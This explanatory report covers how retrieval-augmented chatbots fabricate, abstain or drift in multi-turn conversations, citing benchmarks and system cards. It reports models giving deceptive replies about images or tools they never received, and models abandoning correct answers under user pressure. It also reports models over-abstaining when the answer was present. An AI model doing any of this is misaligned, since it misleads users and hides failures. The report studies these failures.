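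A temperature of zero had the lowest fabrication rate in 47% of the combinations. With four temperatures compared, it would have had the lowest rate in only about a quarter of them if temperature had no effect. Zero therefore looks like a reasonable choice for limiting fabrication, although the differences were usually small.

The stronger argument against a temperature of zero is that some replies never end. With long prompts, a model can start repeating itself, and at zero there's no randomness to break the loop. At 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B did this in 14% of replies at a temperature of zero, but in only 2% at a temperature of 1.0.

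Roig developed the test and works for Kamiwaza AI, which sells AI software to businesses. None of the company's own models were in the comparison, but the paper warns businesses like its customers to add safeguards. Nobody had independently replicated the results when Roig published them. The documents were all in English and came from templates. Real manuals and contracts vary more in wording, which could make it easier or harder to spot that an answer is missing. Roig ran the experiment around the end of 2025, when some of the models were already more than a year old, and left out the closed models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

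### Documents that never arrived

Sometimes the model receives only the question, because an upload failed, a scanned file contained no readable text, or a search tool returned an error. This should be the easiest kind of missing information to notice.

OpenAI tested it by taking questions about scientific charts and removing all the images. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports how often two reasoning models gave a deceptive reply, such as reading a value from a chart they had never received. The card also covers a test in which the web browsing tool didn't work:

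| Test | o3 | GPT-5 (reasoning version) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing image, deceptive replies | 87% | 9% |
| Broken browsing tool, deceptive replies | 61% | 11% |
| AbstentionBench, share of required abstentions made | 44% | 53% |

OpenAI trained GPT-5 on tasks with missing inputs and disabled tools, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. The first two tests closely resemble that training. The improvement was much smaller on AbstentionBench, which contains questions that are underspecified, badly posed or impossible to answer. GPT-5 still failed to abstain on almost half of the questions that called for it, so learning to report missing files evidently doesn't necessarily make a model as good at noticing missing facts.

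The improvement also didn't last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published four months later for GPT-5.2, gives these failure rates:

| Test | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing image, strict output format | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Missing image, lenient output format | 34.1% | 54.0% |
| Broken browsing tool | 9.4% | 9.1% |

OpenAI found that the increase came partly from prompts with strict format instructions such as "Only output an integer", though the rate also rose by 20 points when the format was lenient. A model that obeys a strict instruction can't explain that the image is missing, and GPT-5.2 prioritized the format. A developer who wants a model to fill in a form from documents should therefore allow a value such as "not found" in every field.

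OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 asked users for much less context in health conversations than GPT-5.2 did. This made its replies more precise when it already had enough information, but it was worse at asking for context when some might be missing.

The Decoder reports a study in which Asadi, O'Sullivan, Cao and colleagues asked leading models about medical images without supplying the images. Gemini 3 Pro sometimes replied that the result was normal or that it had no diagnosis, but it named a specific disease far more often. A failed upload could therefore lead to an urgent recommendation about a condition the patient doesn't have. The models also reached 70% to 80% of their usual benchmark scores without any images, so a correct answer is poor evidence that a model has seen the file.

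OpenAI's newest models are more likely to mention when a tool has failed. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a test that gave models tasks that would normally require a web search, with the search tool unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the problem about ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In a slightly updated version of the test, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention it nearly 16 times as often as the cheaper GPT-6 Sol.

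OpenAI also reran conversations in which users had reported factual errors, and found that Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol. Outsiders have found the company's hallucination results hard to assess. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that the card gives "barely any details about the evaluation" and doesn't even give the number of test items. Neither test covers the museum's case, in which the model receives the page but the price isn't on it.

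### The cost of abstaining too often

A chatbot can also abstain when the page does contain the answer. If the museum's page lists the closing day and the chatbot says "The page doesn't give the closing day," the answer is unfaithful to the page, and the parent could look elsewhere for information that was in the prompt.

Models sometimes abstain even when they have enough information to answer. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), a test of answering from retrieved text in Japanese and English, measured a rate of 12% for the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B. Smaller models such as Llama 3.1 8B tended to abstain too often, possibly because they couldn't work out the answer. Claude also abstained too often, as it had in an earlier study, where it was the model most prone to do so. Yet many models in the benchmark invented plausible answers when the evidence was insufficient, so a developer can't fix both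 problems just by making models more cautious.

Two figures describe the trade-off. Coverage is the share of questions that a system answers, and the error rate is the share of those answers that are wrong. Suppose the museum's chatbot receives 100 questions and assigns a confidence level to its best answer to each:

| Confidence | Questions | Right if it answers | Wrong if it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
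| High | 50 | 49 | 1 |
| Medium | 30 | 24 | 6 |
| Low | 20 | 5 | 15 |

The museum can then choose when the chatbot should answer:

| Policy | Coverage | Right answers | Wrong answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 100% | 78 | 22 | 22% |
| Answer at medium or high confidence | 80% | 73 | 7 | 8.8% |
| Answer only at high confidence | 50% | 49 | 1 | 2% |

Moving from the first policy to the second prevents 15 wrong answers and loses five right ones. Moving from the second to the third prevents six more wrong answers but loses another 24 right ones. That step is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as a right answer does good. This might be true for drug doses, but probably isn't for ticket prices. Most benchmarks don't penalize wrong answers, which makes the first policy look best.

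A better signal can improve the trade-off itself. Suppose the documents are sufficient for 20 of the 30 medium-confidence questions, and the chatbot would get 19 of those right but only five of the other ten. If it answers only the high-confidence questions and those 20, its coverage is 70%, with 68 right answers and two wrong ones. That is 19 more right answers and one more wrong answer than under the strictest policy.

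Joren and colleagues built a system on this principle. It estimates the risk of a wrong answer from the model's own confidence and a label for whether the text is sufficient, and abstains if the risk is too high. On the HotPotQA dataset, adding the label raised the share of correct answers by more than 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro when it answered about 70% of the questions. For Gemma, the gain was more than 10% at the settings with the highest accuracy. On Musique, where Gemma answered only 18.4% of the questions correctly, the label didn't help.

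They decided against abstaining on every insufficient text because that would lose the many correct answers their models gave in such cases. That makes sense if the aim is to be correct. But if the museum wants its chatbot to answer only from the page, even those correct answers count as errors, and the chatbot should abstain whenever the page is insufficient, however confident the model is. A developer has to choose between these aims before deciding how often a system should abstain.

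## What a conversation adds to the difficulty

Most of the tests so far give a model one question and one set of documents. In a conversation, the system has to search again at every turn, and the prompt fills up with the model's own earlier replies. Both changes create new ways for an answer to go wrong.

Katsis and colleagues designed MTRAG to study this. It contains 110 conversations, averaging 7.7 turns each, about Wikipedia articles, posts from a financial advice forum, government web pages and a cloud provider's documentation. Annotators wrote the questions while chatting with a working RAG system. At each turn they corrected the set of retrieved passages and then, in 92% of turns, edited the reply. Each of the 842 turns is a separate test, in which a model receives the conversation so far and the latest question.

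### Finding the passages

Suppose the museum's website also has a price list with the line "Adults €15, pensioners €9". To answer "And for me?", the system has to find that list, so a model first rewrites the question as a search query.

The rewriting model has to link "and" to the question about the price, not the one about Mondays, and "me" to the parent. "What does entry to the museum cost for me?" gets both right. "What does an adult ticket cost?" would probably make the price list easier to retrieve, since price lists rarely contain "me". But it relies on a guess about who is asking, which would probably break MTRAG's rule against new concepts.

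If the rewriting model picks the wrong earlier question, it might write a query about whether the museum is open to the parent on Monday. The search then returns the opening days, and the answering model replies that it can't find an adult price. That reply is faithful to the passages in the prompt, but the website does list the price.

Katsis and colleagues measured recall, the share of relevant passages that appear in the top five results. Even with rewriting, the best of their three search engines had a recall of 0.89 on first turns and 0.47 on later ones.

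References to earlier turns explain little of this fall. Among the later questions, recall was 0.48 for those that made sense by themselves and 0.42 for those that did not, both far below the first turns. The opening questions may have been easier to search for. Some came from existing question-answering datasets, and annotators wrote the others from selected documents, so a matching text usually existed. For later turns, annotators were instructed to vary the passages that their questions needed.

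Rosenthal and colleagues made the search harder in MTRAG-UN, the follow-up from February 2026. It has 666 conversations and tests one turn from each, with a preference for difficult ones. About 46% of the questions in its search test are non-standalone, compared with 18% in MTRAG. The table gives recall for the best search engine:

| Questions | Latest turn only | Rewritten query |
|---|---|---|
| MTRAG, all | 0.49 | 0.52 |
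| MTRAG-UN, all | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| MTRAG-UN, standalone | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| MTRAG-UN, non-standalone | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Rewriting helped most with questions that depended on earlier turns, and afterwards the search did better on them than on standalone questions. It still missed about half of the relevant passages.

Recall was lowest on two new collections of company websites, at 0.32 for banks and 0.39 for telecoms firms. Rosenthal and colleagues suggest that similar pages from different companies partly explain this. A question about the fee for a current account matches every bank's page, much as Treasury statements in Seekr's test matched questions about a different year.

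### Answering in later turns

Later turns were also harder when search errors were ruled out. Katsis and colleagues gave nine models the passages that annotators had chosen, and the models almost always scored better on first turns than on later ones. The annotators had also corrected the earlier replies in these prompts. Nobody corrects a live chatbot's replies, so the test leaves out one of the main risks of a long conversation, that the model builds on its own mistakes.

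Scores fell further with real search results, but less than the low recall might suggest. An LLM judge gave the human-written replies 0.94 out of 1. GPT-4o scored 0.73 with the annotators' passages and 0.66 with the search results, and Llama 3.1 405B scored 0.70 and 0.63. Models can sometimes answer from earlier turns, other passages or memory, and an overall score doesn't show which they did.

All the models had trouble with unanswerable questions. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B scored poorly on them, though much better than models from other developers. Two smaller Llama models did better, but only because they abstained too often in general. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model chose correctly between answering and abstaining in 71% of tests, compared with 89% for GPT-4o.

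On MTRAG-UN, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models frequently abstained when the passages lacked the answer, which Rosenthal and colleagues call a stark improvement on the earlier results. Most of the other models still did worse on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones. The study tested 13 open-weight models from 2024 and 2025, not the leading proprietary models of late 2026.

*NC-Bench* (Moore, An and colleagues, 2026), a much smaller test, included 20 conversations in which a passage didn't support the user's question. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 responded appropriately in 17 of them. The best of six open models, none larger than 8 billion parameters, did so in 13.

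### Vague questions

Suppose the museum offers a guided tour, an audio tour and a school tour, and the parent asks, "How much is the tour?" This question is underspecified rather than unanswerable, because the documents contain three answers and the parent hasn't said which tour they mean.

The right reply in MTRAG-UN depends on how many meanings the question could have. If there are two or three, the model should briefly answer each. If there are about four to eight, it should list them, and if there are more, it should ask an open question. In every case it should end by asking the user for more information.

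All the models did badly on these questions. They tended to assume one plausible meaning and answer, even though the prompt included an instruction to say when they needed more information from the user. "The audio tour costs €5" could be faithful to the documents and still answer a question that the parent didn't ask, which a faithfulness score wouldn't detect.

The scoring was fairly strict. A reply such as "I can't answer because I don't have your location" failed because it didn't ask for the location. Some of the failed replies may therefore have mentioned that information was missing, although Rosenthal and colleagues say that models generally assumed a meaning and answered.

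Models also scored lower when users questioned or misunderstood the previous answer than when they asked an ordinary follow-up question.

### Missing evidence and unused evidence

Scores on first and later turns are hard to compare because the questions are different. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a test that uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 out of 100 on opening questions to 59.0 on the next turn, but the follow-up questions may just have been harder.

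A fairer test gives models the same task both in a single message and spread over several turns. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. They tested 15 models on six tasks, including programming, arithmetic and summarising documents. Average performance was 39% lower than when the models received the whole instruction at once. When the same pieces arrived together as a list, the models kept 95% of their original performance, so the rewording wasn't the main cause. The models often answered before they had all the information, and then relied too heavily on those early attempts.

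Their models are now old, but newer models show the same effect. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the comparison in September 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna lost 14 points out of 100, Grok 4.5 lost 16 and the older GPT-4o lost 19. Summarising a set of documents, the task closest to document question answering, was the most stable of the six tasks.

The models probably keep the underlying ability. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) blame a failure to understand what the user wants. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small models to imitate their own single-turn behaviour when the information came in pieces. The models then reached 92% to 100% of their single-turn performance without learning from a stronger model.

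Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, added a search step to this kind of test. They took 750 questions that require facts from more than one passage, and ran 1.5 million simulated conversations with ten models and seven search methods. One question was when the *Real Housewives* series from the largest city of the state where WEKL, a radio station, transmits had started. Each question came in three forms:

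- the complete question in one message
- the same information in pieces, all in one message
- one piece per turn

Comparing the first two forms shows how much performance drops when the question is reworded, and comparing the last two shows how much it drops when the question is spread over several turns.

Each answer's score depended on how many words it shared with the correct answer, so the results concern correctness and not faithfulness. When the search query contained all the user's messages so far, the average score fell from 43.6 out of 100 with the complete question to 38.5 with one piece per turn, a relative drop of 11.7%. When the query contained only the latest message, the drop was 16.3%. GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest scores but still fell from 57.4 to 52.0, while Gemma-4-31B lost less than a point.

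These figures probably understate the problem, because Handa and Azad counted the best answer in each conversation. In one conversation about the *Real Housewives* question, Llama-3.3-70B gave the start date of the New York series as soon as the user mentioned the programme's name. Two turns later, after learning about WEKL, it gave the correct date for the Atlanta series. The conversation counts as a success, but a user who stopped reading after the first date would have been misled. The search failed on the turn in between, when the query "The series is from the largest city of the state" returned results that included a Chinese film and a Taiwanese temple.

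The cost of rewording depended heavily on how the search method used the query:

| Method | Searches by | Score, complete question | Lost to rewording | Lost to spreading over turns | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Words | 36.5 | 11.7 | −5.2 | 6.5 |
| RAPTOR | Meaning | 46.4 | 8.1 | −2.2 | 5.8 |
| Dense search | Meaning | 45.4 | 7.2 | −1.2 | 6.0 |
| HippoRAG2 | Meaning | 50.6 | 7.1 | −0.3 | 6.8 |
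| ToG-2 | Names | 44.4 | 2.8 | 0.9 | 3.7 |
| LightRAG | Keywords | 36.3 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.1 |
| HippoRAG | Names | 45.6 | 1.4 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| No documents | – | 23.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 |

The first four methods compare the query's text with the collection, either directly or through a numerical representation of its meaning, so a change of wording affects what they find. Handa and Azad call this "lost in translation". The methods that search by names or keywords first use a language model to extract these from the query, and the names stay the same when the wording changes. Negative numbers in the table are gains. These can occur because spreading a question over several turns gives the system several searches, and a later search can find what a single one missed.

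Handa and Azad found that models scored lower when a question came one piece at a time, even if the system had retrieved every supporting passage. They compared pairs of conversations in which retrieval was complete both times, and the average score was 73.7 for the complete question and 62.1 for the pieces. The gap averaged 11.6 points and ranged from 4.0 for Gemma-4-31B to 19.0 for Qwen3-14B.

They interpret this as a failure to combine evidence across turns. Part of the gap may have a simpler cause. Their models received the earlier messages but only the passages from the latest search, so a passage found in the second turn could be missing from the prompt by the fourth. Dropped passages probably don't explain the whole gap, because when the query contained all the user's messages, the last search alone found 51% of the supporting passages on average, compared with 56% for all the searches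 together. But a system that kept useful passages in the prompt would avoid this part of the loss.

Conversation also made the results less predictable. Handa and Azad ran each test five times. The gap between good and bad runs grew by 47%, while the good runs were only about two points worse.

One possible remedy is to restate everything the user has said in a single message at the end. In Laban and Hayashi's tests, which involved no search, this raised GPT-4o's average on four tasks from 59.1 to 76.6, compared with 93.0 when the model received the complete instruction. Handa and Azad tried it with three models and also used the restatement as the search query. It recovered 92% to 123% of the loss with the three methods that search by names or keywords, so some systems did slightly better than with the original question. It recovered only 7% to 39% with the other four. A list of fragments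 contains all the information but doesn't resemble the text the search should find. Restating the earlier pieces at every turn is more practical, because nobody knows in advance which turn will be the last. This gave a similar pattern, though it made BM25 slightly worse.

Unlike MTRAG, Handa and Azad didn't test a model that rewrites the query. Such a model could turn the fragments back into a proper question, so a system with one may lose less to rewording. A promising design would give the full restatement to the answering model and a rewritten question to the search engine.

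### Errors that persist

Suppose the chatbot answers "And for me?" with an invented price of €12, and the parent then asks what the two of them will pay. The chatbot replies, "€12 in total, because your daughter gets in free." The arithmetic is right and the free entry is on the page, but the total depends on the invented price. That price is now part of the prompt, and the model may use it as it would a sentence from the website.

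Some measures of faithfulness would miss this error. MTRAG lets a reply draw support from earlier turns, which is reasonable when people have corrected those turns. In a live system, the same rule would let one hallucination count as evidence for the next. A safer rule would accept as evidence the documents and what users say about themselves, such as the daughter's age, but not the model's earlier claims.

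In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) found errors of this kind in real chat logs and call them context pollution. In one example, a user asked for code that plotted data one way and later asked for a different method. The model kept a setting that suited only the first method, which caused a bug. When the researchers removed the earlier reply, the model wrote correct code.

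They also tested whether four models, including GPT-5.2, needed to see their own earlier replies. Replacing each reply with a one-sentence summary often gave equally good or better answers, according to an LLM judge. About 36% of the follow-up messages made sense without any of the earlier conversation. However, these were general chats, not document question answering. A summary that repeats a false claim, such as "The assistant said that adults pay €12", would also mislead the model as much as the original reply.

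The quality of the earlier replies may matter more than their number. *KnowMT-Bench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 801 questions about medicine, finance and law, both alone and after one to four preparatory questions that each model answered itself. Most models gave less accurate final answers after the preparatory questions, but accuracy didn't fall steadily as more were added. Weaker models gave better final answers when they received GPT-4o's earlier answers in place of their own.

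Documents largely removed this effect for the one small model the researchers tested with retrieval. Without documents, its factual score fell from 19.7 out of 100 when it answered the question alone to 17.2 in conversation. With documents, it scored 42.9 on the question alone and 43.2 in conversation with a search at every turn. That difference of 0.3 is too small to mean much, although Chen and colleagues describe it as a reversal of the decline. A single search before the last answer gave 42.6, so nearly all the benefit came from having relevant text for the final question.

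To test the effect of earlier replies more directly, Li and colleagues took completed conversations, replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write the last one again. The average score rose only from 55.0 to 57.7. On tasks with a right or wrong result, the change turned 303 of 595 failures into successes, but also 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Replacing the earlier replies helped most when models were choosing commands for other software, and it hurt when they were writing code, where earlier replies often contain useful work.

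Next, the researchers replaced one reply at a time in selected conversations that had gone wrong. In 48% of the conversations scored as either right or wrong, at least one of these replacements led to a correct final answer. This figure overstates how often a single bad reply caused the failure, because each conversation had about six chances to succeed and a model can succeed on a second attempt with nothing changed. Li and colleagues compared edited versions of 40 conversations with one model to unedited reruns, and editing helped by only 8.5 points out of 100 on average. The harmful replies weren't consistently near the end of the conversation, so deleting the oldest or newest replies wouldn't reliably solve the problem.

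### Yielding to the user

The user can also introduce errors. If the parent says, "I thought adults paid €10," a chatbot that had correctly said it couldn't find the price might now agree.

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, studied this with 17 models and three sets of multiple-choice medical questions. They first offered each model two options, the right answer and a wrong one. If the model chose correctly, they suggested another wrong answer at each turn and asked whether it wanted to stick or switch. In a second version, every suggested answer was wrong, and the model had to choose "None of the above" and stay with it, which is a form of abstention. The table gives results for four of the larger models on questions from the US medical licensing exam:

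| Model | Right answer, all options shown at once | Chose and kept the right answer | Chose and kept "None of the above" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.5% | 89.8% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 85.5% | 80.0% | 41.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 56.3% | 32.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 72.4% | 70.8% | 33.8% |

GPT-5.2 almost always kept a right answer once it had one. All four models were much worse at maintaining that none of the suggestions was right. Guo and colleagues also report that abstention on these questions fell by an average of 32.4 percentage points in conversation, but that figure is unreliable because the table it comes from repeats the accuracy scores where the starting abstention rates should be.

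Models should sometimes change their answers, so Guo and colleagues also tested whether models that had abstained would accept a right answer when one was suggested. On one of the three sets, GPT-5.2 accepted 93% of right suggestions and 20% of wrong ones, while GPT-4o accepted 94% of right suggestions and 53% of wrong ones. Qwen3-32B accepted right and wrong suggestions at the same rate, 47%, which Guo and colleagues call blind switching.

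The Qwen3 result may instead reflect trouble with the test format. On a set with four options per question, three of the Qwen3 models kept the right answer to the end about 13% of the time, although they had scored 61% to 70% with all the options in view. Flipping a coin at each of the three choices would give 12.5%. If these models had trouble with the format, their results are weak evidence of how easily they give in to users.

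Guo and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences teaches models to agree with people, but they didn't test this. Their study also didn't use documents, so the models had to defend their judgements from memory. A chatbot with the museum's page in its prompt can check a user's suggestion against the text, which might make it firmer. But models' weakness in defending an abstention is still a concern, because a page without an adult price doesn't contradict a suggestion of €10. A faithful reply would be, "That may be right, but the page doesn't give an adult price, so I can't confirm it."

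## Retrieval-augmented and fine-tuned systems compared with closed-book and zero-shot models

Developers can try to make a chatbot's answers more faithful by adding a search step, fine-tuning the model, or switching to a newer one. Many published comparisons change two or all three of these at once, which makes it hard to tell what caused an improvement. The most useful studies change only one. The earliest of these studies tested systems that work quite differently from a modern chatbot with a search engine.

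### How the early trained systems combine passages

Shuster and colleagues describe the original RAG system as a retriever, which finds passages, and a generator, which writes the reply. The retriever converts the conversation x and each passage z into lists of numbers. To score a passage, it multiplies each number in the passage's list by the matching number in the conversation's list and adds up the results. It then turns the scores into probabilities, p_η(z | x), where η stands for the retriever's weights.

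The generator reads the conversation with one passage at a time. Five passages therefore produce five different predictions for the next token, and the system has to combine them. One version, RAG-Sequence, uses

p(y | x) ≈ Σ_z p_η(z | x) Π_m p_θ(y_m | x, z, y_1 … y_{m−1})

and another, RAG-Token, uses

p(y | x) ≈ Π_m Σ_z p_η(z | x) p_θ(y_m | x, z, y_1 … y_{m−1})

The last factor is the generator's probability for token m of the reply, given passage z and the tokens before m. Π_m multiplies over the tokens and Σ_z adds over the passages. RAG-Sequence computes the whole reply's probability under each passage and then takes a weighted average. RAG-Token takes a new weighted average at every token. Both formulas include the retriever's probabilities, so training on good replies also trains the retriever to favor the passages that lead to them.

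Averaging at every token can blend facts from different passages. Suppose the retriever returns two passages and gives each a probability of 50%. One comes from the museum's page (closed on Mondays, adults €15) and the other from a different museum's page (closed on Tuesdays, adults €8). The reply has the form "It closes on … and adults pay …". Suppose also that the generator takes each detail from the passage it is reading 90% of the time, and produces the other museum's detail 10% of the time:

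| Reply | RAG-Sequence | RAG-Token |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, €15 | 41% | 25% |
| Tuesday, €8 | 41% | 25% |
| Monday, €8 | 9% | 25% |
| Tuesday, €15 | 9% | 25% |

The last two replies are true of neither museum, and RAG-Token produces them half the time. Under RAG-Sequence, a reply that starts with "Monday" probably came from the first page, so that page's effective weight rises from 50% to 90% for the rest of the reply. RAG-Token resets the weight to 50% for each new token. The example exaggerates the difference, because a real generator also conditions on its earlier tokens and may produce a price that fits the day. Mixing pages is useful when one page gives a museum's closing day and another gives the same museum's prices.

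In Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD), an encoder reads each passage separately along with the conversation, and a decoder can attend to all the results at once as it writes the answer. Because FiD doesn't average separate predictions, it can in principle learn which facts belong together. However, it doesn't use the retriever's probabilities, so training it doesn't improve the search. Shuster and colleagues therefore trained a retriever with RAG and then used it with FiD, a combination they call FiD-RAG.

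### Adding retrieval to a fine-tuned model

Shuster and colleagues tested these systems on Wizard of Wikipedia in 2021. They built all the systems below on BART, a 400-million-parameter language model, and fine-tuned them on the same conversations. Comparing BART with and without retrieval therefore isolates the effect of retrieval better than most later studies do.

Experts from the researchers' own lab rated 100 replies from each system, all on topics that didn't occur in the training data. The table shows how many replies contained something false, how many contained some correct knowledge, and how many the experts found engaging:

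| System | Passages | Something false | Some correct knowledge | Engaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART alone | 0 | 68.2% | 34.1% | 85.5% |
| RAG-Sequence | 5 | 9.6% | 94.9% | 71.2% |
| RAG-Token | 5 | 17.0% | 93.2% | 77.4% |
| RAG-Token | 25 | 21.5% | 88.7% | 81.9% |
| FiD-RAG | 5 | 7.9% | 96.1% | 78.0% |
| FiD-RAG | 25 | 19.8% | 81.4% | 81.4% |

Retrieval clearly helped, since a fall from 68.2% to 7.9% is far too large to be chance. RAG-Token made more false statements than RAG-Sequence, which fits the blending explanation, but the 7-point gap could easily be chance with 100 replies from each. FiD-RAG also combines passages and had the lowest rate, so combining them isn't harmful in itself.

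Giving the systems more text made them less accurate. FiD-RAG's rate of false replies more than doubled when it received 25 passages instead of five. With 25 passages, RAG-Token scored better on the usual automatic metrics, but experts found more false statements in its replies. A developer who relied on those metrics would have chosen the less accurate setting.

The experts found every retrieval system less engaging than BART alone, and Shuster and colleagues attribute this to replies that stuck too closely to the retrieved text. One variant that searched separately for each turn of the conversation scored 85.0% for engagement, almost as high as BART, but 21.0% of its replies contained something false.

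"Hallucination" in this study means a false statement. Experts judged whether any part of a reply was factually incorrect, and they could mark a reply as unclear. One system called the footballer Thierry Henry the current manager of Monaco. The researchers didn't mark this as false because it agreed with their copy of Wikipedia, though it was out of date by the time of the study. BART without retrieval claimed that Henry was born in 1931 and had played for England's youth teams.

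These rates can't be compared with those from audits that look for unsupported statements. Dziri and colleagues found unsupported material in most of the human-written replies in the same collection, so the 7.9% figure doesn't show that FiD-RAG was more faithful than the people whose replies it was trained on.

Another comparison suggests that search was still a major weakness. On topics seen in training, the word overlap between BART's replies and the text the human writer had used (Knowledge F1) was 17.7 out of 100 without retrieval and 26.0 with RAG. It rose to 61.2 when the researchers gave BART that text directly. Part of the gap between 26.0 and 61.2 is unavoidable, because a retriever can find a different passage that is equally suitable.

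### Fine-tuned systems and prompted GPT models

By 2023, a developer could skip the training and put the passages into the prompt of a general-purpose model. Chiesurin, Dimakopoulos and colleagues (2023) compared the two approaches in *The Dangers of trusting Stochastic Parrots*, using TopiOCQA, a set of conversations about Wikipedia in which the topic changes between turns. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3 with and without passages, and a much smaller FiD system fine-tuned on TopiOCQA. Two annotators judged 500 replies from each. A reply counted as faithful if it answered the question and was supported by the passage known to contain the answer.

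| Source of replies | Retrieved passages | Fine-tuned on TopiOCQA | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | No | No | 22.0% |
| GPT-3 | Yes | No | 39.6% |
| FiD | Yes | Yes | 57.8% |
| People | – | – | 93.0% |

The first two rows show the effect of retrieval on one model, a gain of 17.6 points. The next 18.2 points are harder to attribute, because FiD differs from GPT-3 in training, design and size. Chiesurin and colleagues also kept GPT-3's prompt basic to reproduce what an ordinary user would get. A clear instruction to stick to the passages might have narrowed the gap.

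The scores also don't measure how faithful the two systems with retrieval were to the text they received, because the annotators checked replies only against the correct passage, which the search may not have found. GPT-3 without documents could pass only by remembering the facts in that passage. Many replies contained extra information that may have been true, but the researchers didn't check it.

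A larger group of annotators nevertheless chose GPT-3's replies more often than FiD's. They saw the correct passage and two replies to the same question, and could choose either, both or neither. They chose GPT-3 with passages 70% of the time and FiD 43% of the time, although 48% of the GPT-3 replies they chose were unfaithful. GPT-3's replies averaged 24 words, compared with nine for FiD, and repeated far more of the user's wording.

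Chiesurin and colleagues suspected that this repetition makes a reply seem trustworthy. They edited faithful replies to create versions that differed in only one feature of the wording, then asked people which version they trusted more. People chose the version that repeated more of the question 58% of the time and the other 32% of the time. They also preferred short full sentences to fragments, by 66% to 26%. If a parent asks what an adult ticket costs, they would therefore probably trust "An adult ticket costs €15" more than "€15", though both contain the same information. The same wording could also make an invented price more convincing.

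Adlakha and colleagues ran prompted models and FiD on the same conversations, and their results look more favourable to prompting. They measured correctness with two scores. Recall is the share of the words in a reference answer that also appear in the model's answer. F1 also penalises the model for words that aren't in the reference. For faithfulness, they gave the prompted models the correct passage and measured K-Precision, the share of an answer's words that appear in it. They also told the models to say "I don't know" if the passage lacked the answer, and counted abstentions with an irrelevant passage and with the correct one:

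| Model | F1 | Recall | K-Precision | Abstained, irrelevant passage | Abstained, correct passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD (fine-tuned) | 58.5 | 61.6 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | 34.3 | 67.4 | 69.6 | 88.2% | 31.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 22.8 | 61.4 | 65.4 | 79.1% | 52.4% |
| Flan-T5 | 43.2 | 52.5 | 86.4 | 40.8% | 7.7% |
| Alpaca | 26.7 | 43.4 | 66.8 | 1.3% | 0.8% |

FiD scored much higher than GPT-3.5 on F1 but lower on recall. After fine-tuning, FiD wrote answers as short as the references, which average 11 words, and this raised its F1. Adlakha and colleagues trust recall more than F1 because it agreed better with human judgements of 1,200 answers (a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.47 for F1). However, recall favours longer answers, since extra sentences can raise it but never lower it. Taken together, these results suggest that GPT-3.5 was at least roughly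 as correct as FiD, even though FiD was trained for this exact task.

FiD also read many more passages than the prompted models. Extra passages raise the chance of including the answer, but they can also distract a model, as they seem to have done in Shuster and colleagues' test. It is therefore unclear whether reading more helped or hurt FiD.

A model described as "prompted" may still have trained on the task. Flan-T5's training included examples from two of the study's three datasets, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, but not TopiOCQA. It had the highest recall of any model on HotpotQA, at 71.3, but trailed FiD on TopiOCQA.

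Adlakha and colleagues didn't test FiD for faithfulness, so their study can't show whether fine-tuning makes a system more faithful. Among the prompted models, correctness and faithfulness did not always go together. Flan-T5 kept closest to the passage's wording, while GPT-3.5 gave more correct answers but used more words from outside the passage. None of the four models was good at judging when to abstain. Alpaca almost always answered, while GPT-3.5 usually rejected irrelevant passages but also abstained on nearly a third of the questions when it had the correct passage.

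### ChatQA and the case for fine-tuning

*Comprehensive Comparison of RAG Methods Across Multi-Domain Conversational QA* (2026) describes fine-tuning and retrieval as the two typical ways to adapt a language model to this kind of task. Developers can also combine them. The best-known example from the GPT-4 period is *ChatQA* (Liu, Ping and colleagues, 2024), a family of NVIDIA models built by fine-tuning Meta's Llama models and others to answer from documents in conversation.

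In the first of two training stages, the models learned general conversation and instruction following from 128,000 examples. The second stage added examples that contained a document. These included existing question-answering datasets and 7,000 new conversations, averaging five turns, in which annotators asked and answered questions about a document.

To teach models to abstain, the researchers had annotators mark every part of a document that was relevant to a question. They then deleted those parts and made "Sorry. I cannot find the answer based on the context" the correct reply. About 1,500 such turns were enough to bring the 70-billion-parameter model within about 3.5 points of GPT-4 on questions that tested abstention.

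Liu and colleagues tested the models on ten conversational datasets. When a document was too long to fit into the prompt, every model received the same retrieved passages, so the comparison removes the difference that complicates Adlakha and colleagues' results. The scores below are averages over nine of the datasets, since the Llama 3 version of ChatQA had trained on the tenth:

| Base model (70 billion parameters) | Meta's own chat version | ChatQA version | Difference |
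|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 44.6 | 53.9 | 9.3 |
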